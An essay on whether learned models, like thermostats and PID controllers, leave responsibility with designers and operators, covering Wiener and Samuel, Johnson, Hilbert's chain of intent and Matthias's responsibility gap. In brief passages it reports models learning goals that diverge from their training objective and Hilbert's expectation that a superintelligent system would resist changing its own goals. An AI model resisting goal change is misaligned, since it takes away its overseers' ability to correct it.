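# Should learned models be treated as ordinary configured control systems? The responsibility of designers and operators

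## Conventional controllers, learned models and kinds of responsibility

A controller, such as a thermostat, cruise control or autopilot, is a device or program that measures a process and acts on it to bring it to a desired state. Engineers write the rule that a conventional controller uses to turn measurements into actions, and operators adjust its settings. When it does harm, people expect the engineers and operators to answer for it. In machine learning, people instead choose a goal and supply examples or an environment to practise in, and a training procedure finds the numbers (weights) that determine what the program does. The resulting program, called a learned model, may run a heat pump, steer a car or write software, and its makers often cannot predict its behaviour in detail. Engineers, philosophers and lawyers disagree about whether this changes who is responsible when a learned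 model does harm.

### Feedback and gains

Pearson's *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control*, a textbook chapter, describes how a household thermostat works over a morning. The air outside stays at 50°F, and at 6 a.m. the setpoint, the temperature the household wants, rises from 55°F to 65°F. The room is now colder than the setpoint, so the thermostat opens the gas valve and the furnace lights. Heat enters the house faster than it leaks out, and the room warms. Once the room is slightly warmer than the setpoint, the furnace turns off. The room then cools to slightly below the setpoint, and the cycle repeats. In what engineers call feedback, the controller measures the result of each action and uses that measurement to determine the next one.

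The same chapter quantifies the benefit of feedback using a simplified car in which one degree of throttle changes the speed by 10 miles an hour and a 1% hill reduces it by 5. A cruise control that sets the throttle once for 65, without using speedometer readings, slows to 60 on that hill. One that sets the throttle by multiplying the difference between the desired and measured speeds by 10 loses only about 0.05 miles an hour on the hill, though it also runs about 0.6 miles an hour slow on the flat. A larger multiplier, or gain, would shrink both errors, but real engines respond with a delay, and too much gain then makes the response worse or even unstable, much as a public-address system squeals when the amplifier is turned up too far.

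Most industrial controllers use a rule with three gains, the PID law (for proportional, integral and derivative):

u = Kp·e + Ki·∫e dt + Kd·de/dt

Here e is the error, the setpoint minus the measured value, and u is the signal that goes to the valve, motor or throttle. Kp sets how strongly the controller responds to the present error. On its own, this term tends to leave a standing offset like the car's 0.6 miles an hour, because holding the speed takes some throttle and a proportional rule supplies none when the error is zero. Ki removes that offset. The integral adds up past error, so its term keeps growing as long as any error remains, and the system can settle only where the error is zero. Kd responds to how fast the error is changing, which lets the controller ease off before it overshoots. The Kd term also makes the controller sensitive to sensor noise, and plant operators often switch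 it off because it is hard to tune.

A small example shows how much an engineer can know about a gain in advance. Let x be the deviation from the setpoint, and suppose that it grows by a tenth at every step if nobody acts:

x(k+1) = 1.1·x(k) + u(k)

The controller pushes back in proportion to the deviation, with u(k) = −K·x(k). Substituting this into the process equation gives x(k+1) = (1.1 − K)·x(k), so each step multiplies the deviation by 1.1 − K. The deviation dies away only if |1.1 − K| is below 1, so K must lie between 0.1 and 2.1. From a starting deviation of 10, K = 0.5 gives 6, 3.6 and 2.16. K = 2 gives −9, 8.1 and −7.29, so the deviation changes sign at each step but still shrinks. K = 2.3 gives −12, 14.4 and −17.28, because each correction overshoots and leaves a larger deviation than before. For linear systems that move in steps, the general rule is that all the eigenvalues must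 have a magnitude below 1, as stated in the lecture slides of Bascetta, an engineer at the Politecnico di Milano. The toy process has a single eigenvalue, 1.1 − K.

So the engineer knows the safe settings before switching on, provided that 1.1 is right. If the true figure could be anything from 1.0 to 1.2, the engineer can still calculate beforehand that gains from 0.2 to 2.0 work in every case. Designing for a whole range of possible processes is called robust control. In *Adaptive Control*, Landau, Lozano and colleagues (2011) simulate a controller designed only for a process that oscillates naturally at 1 radian per second. Its performance fell sharply when they slowed the process to 0.6 radians per second. A robust design was a little slower under the original conditions, but its performance stayed acceptable after the change.

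Configuration here means everything people set on purpose, including where they put equipment as well as the controller's gains. In an example from the Pearson chapter, one author had new ovens installed against the other side of the wall that holds the thermostat. When dinner is in the oven on a cold day, the heat reaches the thermostat, the heating turns off, and the author's study gets very cold. The thermostat is working correctly, so the fault lies in where people placed it and the ovens.

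### How people make a learned policy

The rule u = −K·x is a policy with one adjustable number, K. Recht (2018), in *A Tour of Reinforcement Learning*, defines a policy as a function that takes past states and actions and returns the next action. This definition covers both a thermostat and a neural network. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by acting and receiving a score. Recht gives it the same problem as control theory, which is to find the policy with the highest expected reward over time, given how the system responds to each action. Control theory starts from a well-specified model of that response, while reinforcement learning is for cases in which nobody has such a model.

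Here, "designer" means whoever builds and trains the learned system, and "operator" means whoever puts it to work for a purpose and can stop it.

1. **Objective.** The designer writes down the quantity that training should make large or small. For a heating controller it might combine discomfort with the cost of electricity, and the designer must then decide how much money a degree of discomfort is worth.
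2. **Data.** The designer gathers examples or builds a simulator. Other people may have a large share in this step without knowing it, as the writers of the text behind a language model do.
3. **Architecture.** The designer picks the form of the function, such as a neural network with so many layers. This limits what the model can compute and leaves the values of the weights open.
4. **Hyperparameters.** The designer sets the learning rate, the weight of any penalties and similar quantities, often by trying several values and keeping what works.
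5. **Random start.** A random number generator fills in the first weights. The designer can choose the generator and its seed, but nobody picks these values for what they will make the model do.
6. **Training.** A program runs the model, scores it against the objective, changes the weights slightly in a direction that improves the score, and repeats this a great many times. No person decides on any single change. The designer decides when to stop and which of the resulting models to keep.
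7. **Fixed weights.** The designer freezes the weights and tests the model.
8. **Deployment.** The operator chooses where the model will run, within what limits, and who will watch it.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump and Underfloor Heating Control* (2026) describes a home-heating study in which researchers trained policies with four algorithms in a simulated copy of a house. They chose the policy that best balanced comfort against energy use and installed it in the real house without further training. It kept the rooms within the comfort range apart from brief peaks less than 1°C above the upper limit. At times a room kept warming while the valves to its floor heating were shut, which the researchers attributed to sunshine that the simulation had not reproduced accurately. They could trace that mismatch to the simulator, which people had built. Using simulation first is common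 in building control. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026), a review, describes another project that checks its learned policies in a detailed simulation before running them on a building's hardware.

The toy process shows what training does. Suppose a weight w replaces the gain K, so that the policy is u = −w·x, and the objective is the squared deviation one step later plus a penalty r on the squared effort. For a deviation of 1, the objective is (1.1 − w)² + r·w². Training starts from a random w and adjusts it to reduce the objective, ending at w = 1.1/(1 + r). With no penalty, w is 1.1, which removes the deviation in a single step. With r = 1, w is 0.55, well inside the safe range of 0.1 to 2.1. With r = 20, w is about 0.05, which is too weak, and the deviation grows without limit even though training has minimized the objective the designer chose. With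 one weight, anybody can compare the result with the safe range. A network with millions of weights has no single number to check this way, and where researchers can prove that a learned controller is stable, they need more elaborate methods.

The learning rate is also a gain. In the toy case with no penalty, each training step multiplies the distance between w and 1.1 by one minus twice the learning rate, so training settles only for rates between 0 and 1. Recht told Beyer in *Machine learning in the wild* that the popular training algorithms look like dynamical systems that control theorists have studied since the 1950s. He and two control theorists found that one of these algorithms, the Heavy Ball method, never settles in some cases with its usual settings.

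In the same interview, Recht said that control engineers build on physics and design for the worst disturbance they can bound, while machine learning researchers build on data and mostly treat errors as random. For example, if twenty numbers are each 1 or −1, their worst possible total is 20, but if coin flips choose the signs, the average total is zero and the odds of a 20 are about one in a million. This difference matters for blame because a model that is excellent on average can have rare failures that its designer accepted without looking at them.

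### Controllers that change while they run

The heating policy's weights stayed fixed after training, but other systems keep learning in operation. Some thermostats learn their setpoints from when people are at home. Sony's robot dog AIBO, an example in the handbook chapter *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), learns to respond to its owner's phrases and adapts its walk to the shape of the house. If the weights are fixed, the designer can test the same model that the operator will run. A model that learns in operation may have changed a month after the test, partly because of data its users supplied. Even a model with fixed weights can behave in unfamiliar ways in a situation that nobody tested.

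Control engineers had machines that adjust themselves long before neural networks were common. Annaswamy and Fradkov (2021), in *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning*, trace the idea to a 1957 definition of an adaptive controller as one that monitors its own performance and adjusts its parameters to improve it. In 1958 Whitaker and colleagues gave such a controller an adjustment rule, later known as the MIT rule: dθ/dt = −k·e·∇e. Here θ is a setting of the controller, e is the gap between the machine's output and the desired output given by a reference model, and ∇e is how much e changes for a small change in θ. The rule moves the setting in the direction that reduces the gap. This is gradient descent, which is also used to train neural networks. *Regret Analysis* (2025) dates the start of this form of adaptive control and of machine learning to two publications, a year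 apart, that used gradient descent.

Adaptive control had problems early on. Annaswamy and Fradkov explain that the MIT rule can make a system unstable when the lag between measuring the error and adjusting the setting is long enough. According to *Regret Analysis*, an experimental X-15 aircraft crashed in 1967 while flying with an "adaptive" controller whose gains followed rules of thumb. Theorists then spent two decades working out conditions under which adaptation stays stable.

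The adaptive controllers that came out of that work are more modest than "a machine that learns" suggests. They adjust their parameters online, but their structure stays as the engineers designed it, according to *From Model-Based and Adaptive Control to Evolving Fuzzy Control* (2025). Landau and colleagues state the underlying assumption that, for every condition the process may get into, some setting of the parameters within that structure gives good control, and adaptation only has to find it. They warn that an adaptive controller is not a "black box" that can do without prior knowledge of the process, and add that in practice a further layer often monitors whether conditions are right for adaptation. The autopilots of commercial jets use a more restricted method, gain scheduling, in which the controller changes its gains in flight by looking them up by speed and altitude in a table stored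 before take-off.

Optimising controllers also fall between the thermostat and the neural network. In model predictive control, people write a model of the process and an objective. A program then repeatedly searches for the plan that the model predicts will best meet the objective, and carries out the plan's first step. The building-control review describes cleanrooms that run this way, with energy forecasts about an hour ahead and measured savings over fixed settings. No engineer wrote down the particular actions such a controller takes, yet engineers have long regarded these machines as ordinary, so the absence of written actions cannot alone make learned models special. In this case, though, the engineers can read the model and the objective.

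### Agents, and who configures them

A language-model agent is a program that is built around a model trained on text and can act by using other software. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, note that such models, once they have access to tools or services, can pursue complex goals over long periods without supervision. These systems are configured further after training. When a travel company sets up a booking agent, for example, the designer, an AI developer, has already fixed the weights. The company, as operator, writes standing instructions in ordinary language ("offer refundable fares first"), connects tools such as the reservation system, and grants permissions, for instance to spend up to a certain sum. The end user, who uses the finished system for their own purposes, then adds an instruction by asking for a flight to Lisbon.

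None of this changes the model's weights. The parts of the layer also differ in how reliably they constrain the model. A spending limit enforced by the bank works whatever the model does, whereas an instruction works only to the extent that training has produced a model that follows instructions. An operator who relies on the wording of a prompt therefore depends on the designer's work in a way that an operator who withholds the credit card does not.

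One party can hold more than one role. A householder with a thermostat is both operator and end user, and a company that trains a model and runs it as a service is both designer and operator. The passenger in a driverless taxi is an end user but not the operator, since they can do little more than name a destination.

### Four kinds of responsibility

Suppose a learned heating controller shuts off the heat on a freezing night and a pipe bursts. Porter and colleagues, following the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, distinguish four meanings of the question "Who is responsible?"

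*Causal responsibility* means having been a cause of the outcome. Porter and colleagues prefer a test on which a cause is a necessary element of some set of conditions that was sufficient for the result. The frost, the controller, the designer who trained it and the householder who switched it on all pass this test. Being a cause is not enough to make someone blameworthy. In the handbook chapter's example, a laboratory scientist gets a fly in her eye, stumbles and drops a tube of poison that kills her colleagues. She caused the deaths, and she would also be morally responsible for them if she had dropped the tube on purpose.

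*Role responsibility* is the set of duties that come with a position. The designer may have had a duty to test the controller in hard frost, and the installer a duty to fit an alarm. Porter and colleagues hold that such a duty should be clear, suited to its setting and achievable, and should not conflict with the person's other duties. Requiring a driver to take over instantly from an automated car fails the test of achievability because people cannot do it.

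*Legal responsibility*, or liability, is a legal duty to answer for harm, usually by paying for it. In the common law of negligence, the injured party must show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the harm, and that the harm was of a kind the duty covers. Under strict liability, the maker of a defective heater may have to pay however careful it was. Employers can also be vicariously liable for wrongs their employees commit. Porter and colleagues call causation a necessary condition of liability, but *What's my role?* (2024) points out that a person can be vicariously responsible without having contributed to the harm. The two statements are consistent if the wrong itself must have caused the harm but the law can make someone other than the wrongdoer pay.

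*Moral responsibility* means being a fit target of praise or blame. Porter and colleagues say that AI systems can be neither morally responsible nor liable, because they cannot choose to act otherwise and are not legal persons. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018), philosophers usually require a person to meet two conditions to be morally responsible. The control condition is that the person acted freely. Porter and colleagues put this as having been practically able to choose not to cause the outcome. The knowledge condition is that the person was aware of what they were doing and could reasonably have foreseen the consequences. Someone who flips a switch and sets off an explosion they had no reason to expect has caused it, but may not deserve blame.

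Ignorance does not always excuse people from blame. In the encyclopedia's example, John presses what he thinks is a light switch and starts a treadmill with Mary standing on it. She falls and breaks an arm. If John threw away the instruction booklet unread, or walked past a warning sign above the button, most philosophers would say that he is to blame for his ignorance and that it does not excuse him. They disagree about how specific his foresight had to be. Some say he must have believed that Mary might break her arm, while others say it is enough that he believed somebody might get hurt. This disagreement matters a great deal for learned models. The designer of the heating controller may not have foreseen that it would shut off the heat on that particular night, but may have known well that learned controllers sometimes do badly in weather absent from their training data.

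The name "control condition" can mislead, because "control" also refers to feedback control, which a thermostat has over a room. The control that matters for blame belongs to people, and it can concern their decision to build or switch on a machine, their ability to steer it while it runs, or both. Views differ on which of these is necessary.

A separate difficulty arises when many people contribute to an accident. When the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized in 1987, killing nearly 200 people, investigators found that doors had been left open, the ship was already unstable and its bulkheads were not watertight. The handbook chapter treats this as a case in which several people were responsible but their shares were hard to work out. This differs from nobody being responsible, though the two can look much alike to the victims.

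When a thermostat is badly tuned, the same few people tend to bear all four kinds of responsibility, and they could have worked out the safe settings beforehand. With a learned model, people chose the objective, the data and when to release it, but a procedure they started found the weights. Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that the less control people have over what such machines do, the less they can reasonably be held responsible for it. Does configuring, training and deploying a learned model give people enough control over what it does, and enough knowledge of what it might do, that they should answer for it as they do for a thermostat?

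## The view that learned models are configured instruments

On the instrument view, a learned model is a tool, however elaborate, and responsibility for it stays with the people who made, configured and used it. Holders of this view argue that those who configure, train and deploy a model have enough control and knowledge to answer for it. They accept that learned models surprise their makers, but deny that this shifts the responsibility. The argument predates most of the technology, and two pioneers of the field debated it in the journal *Science* in 1960, over a program that played draughts.

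### Wiener and Samuel

Arthur Samuel, a computer scientist at IBM, wrote a draughts (checkers) program that improved with play. In his paper on the program, Samuel says he gave it the rules, "a sense of direction" and an incomplete list of parameters that might be relevant to the game. The program worked out the parameters' signs and relative weights, which he had left unspecified, and after eight or ten hours of play it played better than he did.

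Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in living things and machines), saw such programs as a warning. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) argued that learning draughts machines "escape from the completely effective control of the man who has made them". He was attacking the popular belief that a machine can produce only what someone has put into it. People found this belief comforting because it seemed to mean they could always step in and change what the machine was doing. Wiener added that automation tends to deprive both designer and operator of an effective understanding of how the machine reaches its conclusions.

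His reason was the way such a machine learns. It scores each possible move by adding up quantities such as command of the board, mobility and number of pieces, each multiplied by a weight. A machine that does not learn keeps the weights its programmer chose, while a learning machine reviews finished games, finds the weights that best separate wins from losses, and uses those in later games. Its programmer chooses the quantities and the aim of winning, but not the final weights. In a later book, *God & Golem, Inc.*, Wiener gives the example of weights of 10, 3 and 2 replacing 9, 4 and 4.

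Wiener thought that people might understand such a machine too late. He compared them to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles work but who cannot stand up because he gets no information about where his limbs are. A stop switch does not help an operator who does not know when to press it. In Wiener's example, the owner of a bottle factory programmed for maximum output goes bankrupt from making too many unsalable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

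Wiener's bottle factory goes wrong because its owner asked for the wrong thing. The machine needs no will of its own for this to happen. Wiener told his readers to make quite sure that "the purpose put into the machine" is the one they really want. He also opposed the idea that nobody is responsible for the result. In *God & Golem, Inc.*, he suspected people of turning to machines partly to escape personal responsibility for dangerous decisions, much as castaways draw lots to decide who will be eaten first.

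Samuel's reply appeared in *Science* that September. He wrote that a machine "is not a genie", that it has no will and that, apart from the occasional malfunction, nothing comes out of it that has not gone in (Today in Science History, *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*). A fuller version of the passage, in Pessimists Archive's newsletter article *The Original AI Doomer*, includes the words "Wiener to the contrary". Samuel held that any intentions the machine seems to have are the programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions derived from these, following rules specified by the programmer".

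The draughts program might give up one piece to take two. Samuel never specified that sacrifice, but he set winning as the goal and wrote the procedure for judging whether a sacrifice helps. He wrote that anyone who thinks something more is going on must either believe in magic or believe that human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as the machine.

Wiener and Samuel were partly addressing different questions. Wiener argued that makers cannot foresee what a learning machine will do or always stop it in time, while Samuel was concerned with where its aims come from, so both can be right. In *God & Golem, Inc.* Wiener granted that "in one sense" the designer had built in all the program's unexpected intelligence. But he added that Samuel should have had no difficulty in beating the program if he had foreseen all its new habits.

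Samuel's defeats by his own program do not prove that the program produced anything nobody had put in. *Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964), a *Fortune* article, reports Samuel's explanation that the machine's memory, accuracy and speed let it finish in seconds an unimaginative analysis that would take a man years. A person can therefore lose to a machine even if he wrote all its rules. The defeats do suggest that Samuel had not worked out the program's moves in advance, and his reply to Wiener does not refute this.

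Samuel also argued that people would remain superior to their machines, but this argument has aged badly. He expected programs to modify their own rules, and even the way they modified them, and he expected one machine to design another. But he told Burck that none of this could happen until people had shown the machine how to proceed, which would require them to understand still more themselves. He allowed one apparent exception, a machine as complex as the brain that acted independently of its makers, and guessed that its chances were about the same as those of every American having a coronary on the same night. Engineers of his day were already building machines whose connections strengthened automatically after a success, and today's neural networks developed from that work. People now train these networks without understanding in any detail what they have trained. If human responsibility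 depended on superior understanding, as Samuel's argument suggests, it would be hard to establish for these networks.

Samuel never changed his position. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) called the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man". In draft comments on one of Wiener's earlier papers, Samuel (1981) accused people who shared Wiener's outlook of "flaying the computer for man's failings". He endorsed one sentence from 1952, in which Wiener wrote that the danger in machines is not an independent will but "a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings". That sentence is close to the bottle factory example, and the two men perhaps agreed more about blame than about anything else.

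### Artefacts and agents

The ethicist Deborah Johnson gave Samuel's position a philosophical form in 2006. According to Johnson, in *Computer systems*, theorists of action typically set five conditions for treating a piece of behaviour as an action that we can judge morally:

1. There is an agent with beliefs, desires and an intention to act.
2. Something happens outwardly, such as a movement of the agent's body.
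3. The agent's inner state causes that outward event.
4. The event has an effect.
5. The effect falls on somebody whom it can help or harm.

Computers plausibly meet the last four conditions. For example, a program's internal state can make it send a signal that turns off a life-support machine, and a patient dies. In Johnson's view, computers fail the first condition because they have no mental states. Even if someone described them as having mental states, they would still lack intentions to act, which she thinks can arise only from an agent's freedom.

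Johnson calls computers moral entities but not moral agents. A running computer behaves as it must, just as a falling rock does, but she does not consider it morally neutral, because people made it intentionally and for a purpose. When somebody acts with a computer, the designer, the machine and the user all contribute to the action, and she wants moral evaluation to cover all three. Examining the machine alone, in her view, separates it from the institutions and habits that produced it. She writes that however independently future systems behave, they will be direct or indirect products of human decisions.

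Joanna Bryson, a professor of ethics and technology at the Hertie School, holds that robots are artefacts for which their owners are responsible. In *Just an Artifact* (2011), she examines why people perceive machines as moral agents, a perception that the title suggests she rejects. Holding owners responsible is practical because a victim can usually find out who owns a machine. But while the owner of a thermostat can see what the dial does, the owner of a learned heating controller had no part in choosing its objective or training data. If that owner must pay for a burst pipe, it is more because somebody must pay and they own the machine than because they did something wrong.

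Johnson's argument also proves less than holders of the instrument view need. It rules out blaming the machine but leaves open whether anyone else is to blame. Her own summary of ordinary moral thinking includes the rule that people are not responsible for consequences they could not foresee. If a designer could not have foreseen what a model would do, and the model is not an agent, that rule seems to excuse everyone. Holders of the instrument view therefore also need an account of what the people involved did.

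### Hilbert's chain of intent

Hilbert (2026) offers such an account in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in October 2026. He teaches communication and computational social science at the University of California, Davis. He declares as a competing interest that he has testified as an expert in litigation over social media algorithms and AI. He thinks that American courts have been reaching similar results on different legal grounds, and he looks to how machine learning works for the principle behind those results.

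Training needs a goal, so somebody has to state one first, and Hilbert goes through the branches of the field to show that somebody always does. In supervised learning, people label the examples and choose the penalty for a wrong answer. In reinforcement learning, they choose the reward. Researchers at DeepMind gave a program the goal of maximising its reward in Atari games, and it found the strategy of boring a tunnel. The makers of most leading language models start by choosing a goal of predicting the next piece of text. Even in "unsupervised" learning, which uses no labels, the researcher decides what counts as success, such as compressing data so that a program can rebuild it.

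Hilbert uses "goal" for what the function encodes and "intention" for a person's act of choosing and endorsing that goal. One of his strongest examples is an American program for identifying patients who needed extra care. Its designers used each patient's past costs as a stand-in for medical need, so Black patients had to be sicker than white patients to get the same help. The program did what its designers had asked, and the harm came directly from the measure they chose.

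Hilbert describes five layers of human choice, and the objective is only the first. They are listed below, each with an example from the case of the learned heating controller and its burst pipe.

| Layer | Who acts | What they decide | For the heating controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. Objective | Investor, AI developer | What training rewards or penalises | How much money a degree of discomfort is worth |
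| 1. Training and alignment | AI developer | Data, architecture, corrective feedback | Whether the simulator includes hard frost |
| 2. Deployment | Provider, deployer | Setting, audience, instructions, safeguards | Whether to fit a fixed minimum temperature |
| 3. User interaction | End user | Particular requests and commands | Asking for the cheapest setting |
| 4. Duty of care | End user, operator | Watching for harm and correcting it | Acting on the first cold-room alarm |

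The designer works mainly in layers 0 and 1, and the operator in layers 2 and 4. Hilbert compares the layers as a whole to bringing up a child. Parents choose the language and values of the home, and the child then receives schooling and discipline, follows the rules of a club and the instructions of a coach, and is corrected when things go wrong. His legal model is the responsibility of parents or animal keepers for harm done by their children or animals.

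People's intentions are more specific at some layers than at others. Hilbert explains this with dice. The maker of a one-sided die knows which face will land up, and intends it. The maker of a fair six-sided die chose the odds but not any particular roll. If rolling the same number five times in a row causes some damage, Hilbert puts the chance of this at 0.01%. That is right for one given number (1 in 7,776), but the chance of a streak of any number is 1 in 1,296, or about 0.08%. The higher figure doesn't weaken his argument, because the maker can calculate it before selling any dice. If 100,000 buyers each roll five times, the maker should expect about 77 damaging streaks. A clear warning might then be enough to shift responsibility from the maker to the person who keeps rolling.

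Hilbert compares a language model to a die with an astronomical number of sides. The company that built it chose the process that set the odds of each output, though not the particular words any user received. He therefore grades the company's responsibility by what it knew or should have known about rare bad outcomes. He takes the grades from criminal law, which ranks purpose highest, followed by knowledge, recklessness and negligence. Civil law has a similar scale, with strict liability at the bottom.

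Hilbert then asks three questions at every layer. The first, *attribution*, is whether the party intended the conduct, and under what description. The designer of the heating controller meant to trade comfort against cost, and the householder meant to save money, but neither meant to freeze a pipe, so neither stands on the top rung. The second, *causation*, is whether the choices at this layer caused the harm, whether harm of that kind was foreseeable, and whether a reasonable alternative design would have made it less likely. A simulator without frost and a controller without a minimum temperature both look hard to defend on these criteria. The third, *apportionment*, is what share of responsibility each party bears. Courts already divide fault among several wrongdoers, and where they cannot separate the contributions, they can hold each wrongdoer liable for the whole.

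Hilbert thinks the chain could break only if a system rewrote its own objective and replaced it with goals that nobody could trace, even indirectly, to human input. He writes that no existing system can do this, and he expects even a superintelligent one to resist such a change, because keeping its present goals helps it to achieve them. In his view, the chain gets longer but does not break when one model supplies the reward for training another. Samuel had drawn a similar line, at a machine that acts independently of its makers. Unlike Samuel, Hilbert does not claim that people understand what they have built. He says that machine learning is useful precisely because its output is unpredictable, and he bases his argument entirely on what people chose.

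### Whether the chain shows more than causation

Everyone in the five layers helped cause the output, but so did the frost. Hilbert therefore needs more than causation to show that they are responsible, and his comparison with parents shows why. He quotes the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig, who thinks a programmer may start a system off as parents do a child, but that at some point its speech stops being the programmer's. Hilbert answers that some liability remains as long as the system "carries traces of the programmer's intent". This is a weak condition, since a forty-year-old burglar still carries traces of his upbringing and we don't hold his parents liable for his burglaries.

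Johnson supplies the best reply. The burglar's parents are not to blame because the burglar is an agent who chose to break in. A learned model is not an agent, so the blame cannot pass to it from the people who built and used it. Hilbert says that his account works without settling whether AI is conscious. That may be true for liability, since the law does not treat these systems as persons, but for moral blame he needs a premise like Johnson's, that the model is not an agent.

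Even if learned models are not agents, they can cause harm that is nobody's fault. Lightning is not an agent either, and when it burns down a well-built barn, there may be nobody to blame. Matthias's argument for a responsibility gap starts from this possibility.

Hilbert tries to close this gap by citing the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, who held that people intend the means they take to their ends. But the designer of the heating controller did not take the means that training produced, and may have learned of them only when the pipe burst. Samuel's "subsidiary intentions" have the same weakness, because a rule can help to meet a person's goal without the person intending the rule.

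A reasonable reply is that designers, like managers, are responsible for the means they deliberately leave open. A sales manager who tells staff to hit a target and takes care not to ask how cannot later excuse their lying to customers by saying it was never in the instructions. A designer who uses training instead of written rules also leaves the means open on purpose, usually because nobody knows how to write the rules. Hilbert similarly says that an employee under "management by objectives" is still following orders. But both comparisons raise a problem for his view. Staff who lie take some of the blame, whereas a model cannot take any, so either the people involved take that share too or nobody does.

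A separate doubt is whether anything could ever meet the condition for breaking the chain. If engineers built a system to pick its own goals, those goals would still trace back to the engineers' decision to build it. If "traceable" means only that human choices came earlier, the chain cannot break, and finding it unbroken does not help in deciding whom to blame. Hilbert might instead mean that the system's goals must still serve the ones people gave it, which researchers can check by experiment. Models sometimes learn a goal that agrees with the objective during training but departs from it afterwards. Hilbert treats this as a downstream consequence of human choices that leaves the chain intact, which suggests that he has the first, weaker meaning in mind.

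### Grading by foreseeability

Hilbert's account depends more on the grading of responsibility than on the chain of human choices. He writes that emergence and unforeseeability reduce the degree of responsibility without cutting the link to human choices. A believer in responsibility gaps could accept nearly all of this. If blame shrinks as foresight shrinks, some harms may be so hard to foresee that almost no blame is left, however many deliberate choices led to them. Hilbert would call that an attenuated chain and Matthias would call it a gap, so Hilbert concedes something to the gap view by treating responsibility as a matter of degree.

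But people already judge the makers of ordinary controllers this way. In the toy process of the previous section, suppose an engineer picks a gain of 0.25, which works for every growth factor from 1.0 to 1.2. If the true factor is 1.3, each step multiplies the deviation by 1.05, so it keeps growing. Whether the engineer is to blame depends on whether there was any reason to expect 1.3. Holders of the instrument view need to claim only that one standard covers both kinds of machine, not that people answer for everything a tool does. Foreseeability can be that standard. It is then a question of fact whether learning gives designers a good excuse more often than ordinary engineering does.

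The die is a misleading comparison on that question because its maker can work out the odds from its shape. Nobody can do this with a language model or test every input. Hilbert himself estimates that GPT-4, a retired model, has about 10^640,000 possible full-length prompts. The user of a die can also stop after seeing four sixes in a row, whereas the user of a chatbot has no such count to watch. A printed warning should therefore excuse the maker of a chatbot less than it excuses the maker of the die.

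Hilbert's best response is that a company can know what kinds of harm to expect without knowing how likely the model is to produce any particular sentence. He cites OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 900 million weekly users, that is 630,000 people. The figure doesn't measure harm caused by the chatbot, but a company that has published it can hardly claim it had no reason to expect conversations with deluded users. And a company that releases a model without finding out how it behaves in such conversations has chosen not to know, like the man who threw away the treadmill's instruction booklet.

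The scope of this reply depends on how broadly we define the "kind" of harm, which revives the philosophers' disagreement over how specific foresight has to be. If the designer of the heating controller had to foresee that night's shut-off, the designer is excused. If it is enough to know that software goes wrong, no designer is ever excused, and the grading becomes strict liability in effect. Hilbert says that we should judge at "the appropriate level of generality", which leaves most of the dispute unresolved.

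His question about alternative designs is more useful. A fixed rule that turns the heating on whenever a room falls below five degrees costs almost nothing and works whatever the learned part does. A designer who left it out is at fault even if they didn't predict the shut-off or understand any of the model's weights. The instrument view is strongest where a cheap safeguard covers a whole class of failures, because the designer's inability to predict the model was the reason to fit one. It is weaker where nobody knows of a safeguard, or where the only one is to leave the model switched off. A designer can still be at fault in those cases for releasing the model, depending on what it is good for and who bears the risk.

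Wiener's point about speed applies to the last of the five layers, in which Hilbert asks users and operators to watch for harm and correct it. He wants more effort to go into this layer when companies learn about their models by releasing them. But operators cannot correct a machine in time if it acts faster than people can follow, and a duty that nobody can carry out is a poor basis for blame. The instrument view can accommodate this by assigning the duty to whoever deployed such a machine without limiting what it could do before someone checked.

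Hilbert admits that tracing intentions will not settle every case. An injured person may be unable to prove which design choice in a very large model caused the harm. When the harm is of a foreseeable kind, Hilbert would therefore have courts presume a defect and require the company to show that it took care. He also points to pooled funds, such as the American scheme for vaccine injuries, which pays about 60% of its awards through settlements without a finding that a vaccine caused the injury. He offers such funds as a complement to liability based on fault, since they would pay victims even where everyone in the chain had acted well.

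## The view that learning leaves a gap in responsibility

On the gap view, learning makes it common for a machine to do harm even when everyone in Hilbert's chain has acted well, and examining their conduct more closely will not find anyone to blame. In 2004 Andreas Matthias, of the University of Kassel's computing centre, developed a worry much like Wiener's into an argument about responsibility.

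### Matthias's argument

Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, begins with the way people assign blame for ordinary machines. For most of the argument he treats moral responsibility and liability together. It has six steps:

1. It is just to hold a person responsible for an outcome only if that person had control over it. This means knowing the relevant facts and being free to choose between different actions in the light of them.
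2. The manufacturer of an ordinary machine passes control to the operator through the operating manual, which sets out what the machine will do in normal use. The operator answers for harm if the machine behaves as the manual describes, and the manufacturer answers if it does not.
3. A machine that learns in operation changes the rules it acts on, in response to surroundings that the manufacturer does not know in advance.
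4. Neither the manufacturer nor the operator can therefore predict what it will do in a particular situation.
5. Neither has enough control, so it is unjust to hold either of them responsible.
6. Societies will not give up these machines, because simpler programs cannot do the same work. The gap will therefore widen.

The manual need not be printed. Everybody knows how a candle behaves, so someone who burns the house down with one is responsible for the fire. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because nobody expects candles to explode. Matthias also accepts that ordinary machines sometimes cause losses that are nobody's fault. In his example, a technician on Earth steers a vehicle on Mars by radio. The signals take 20 minutes to arrive, a sandstorm hides the ground, and the vehicle falls into a hole, so society bears the loss.

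His most everyday example of a gap is a lift. The lifts in a tall office building learn from the traffic how to keep waiting times short. They have to keep learning, because the pattern of service that suits a week-long conference on one floor will be wrong the week after. One day a lift leaves an important executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the executive misses a meeting, at great financial cost. The manufacturer can say that the lift had changed its own parameters since it was installed, so nobody at the company could have predicted or prevented the wait. The company may even be able to prove that the lifts will eventually reach the lowest overall waiting time, but a machine that learns by trial and error has to make some errors while it learns.

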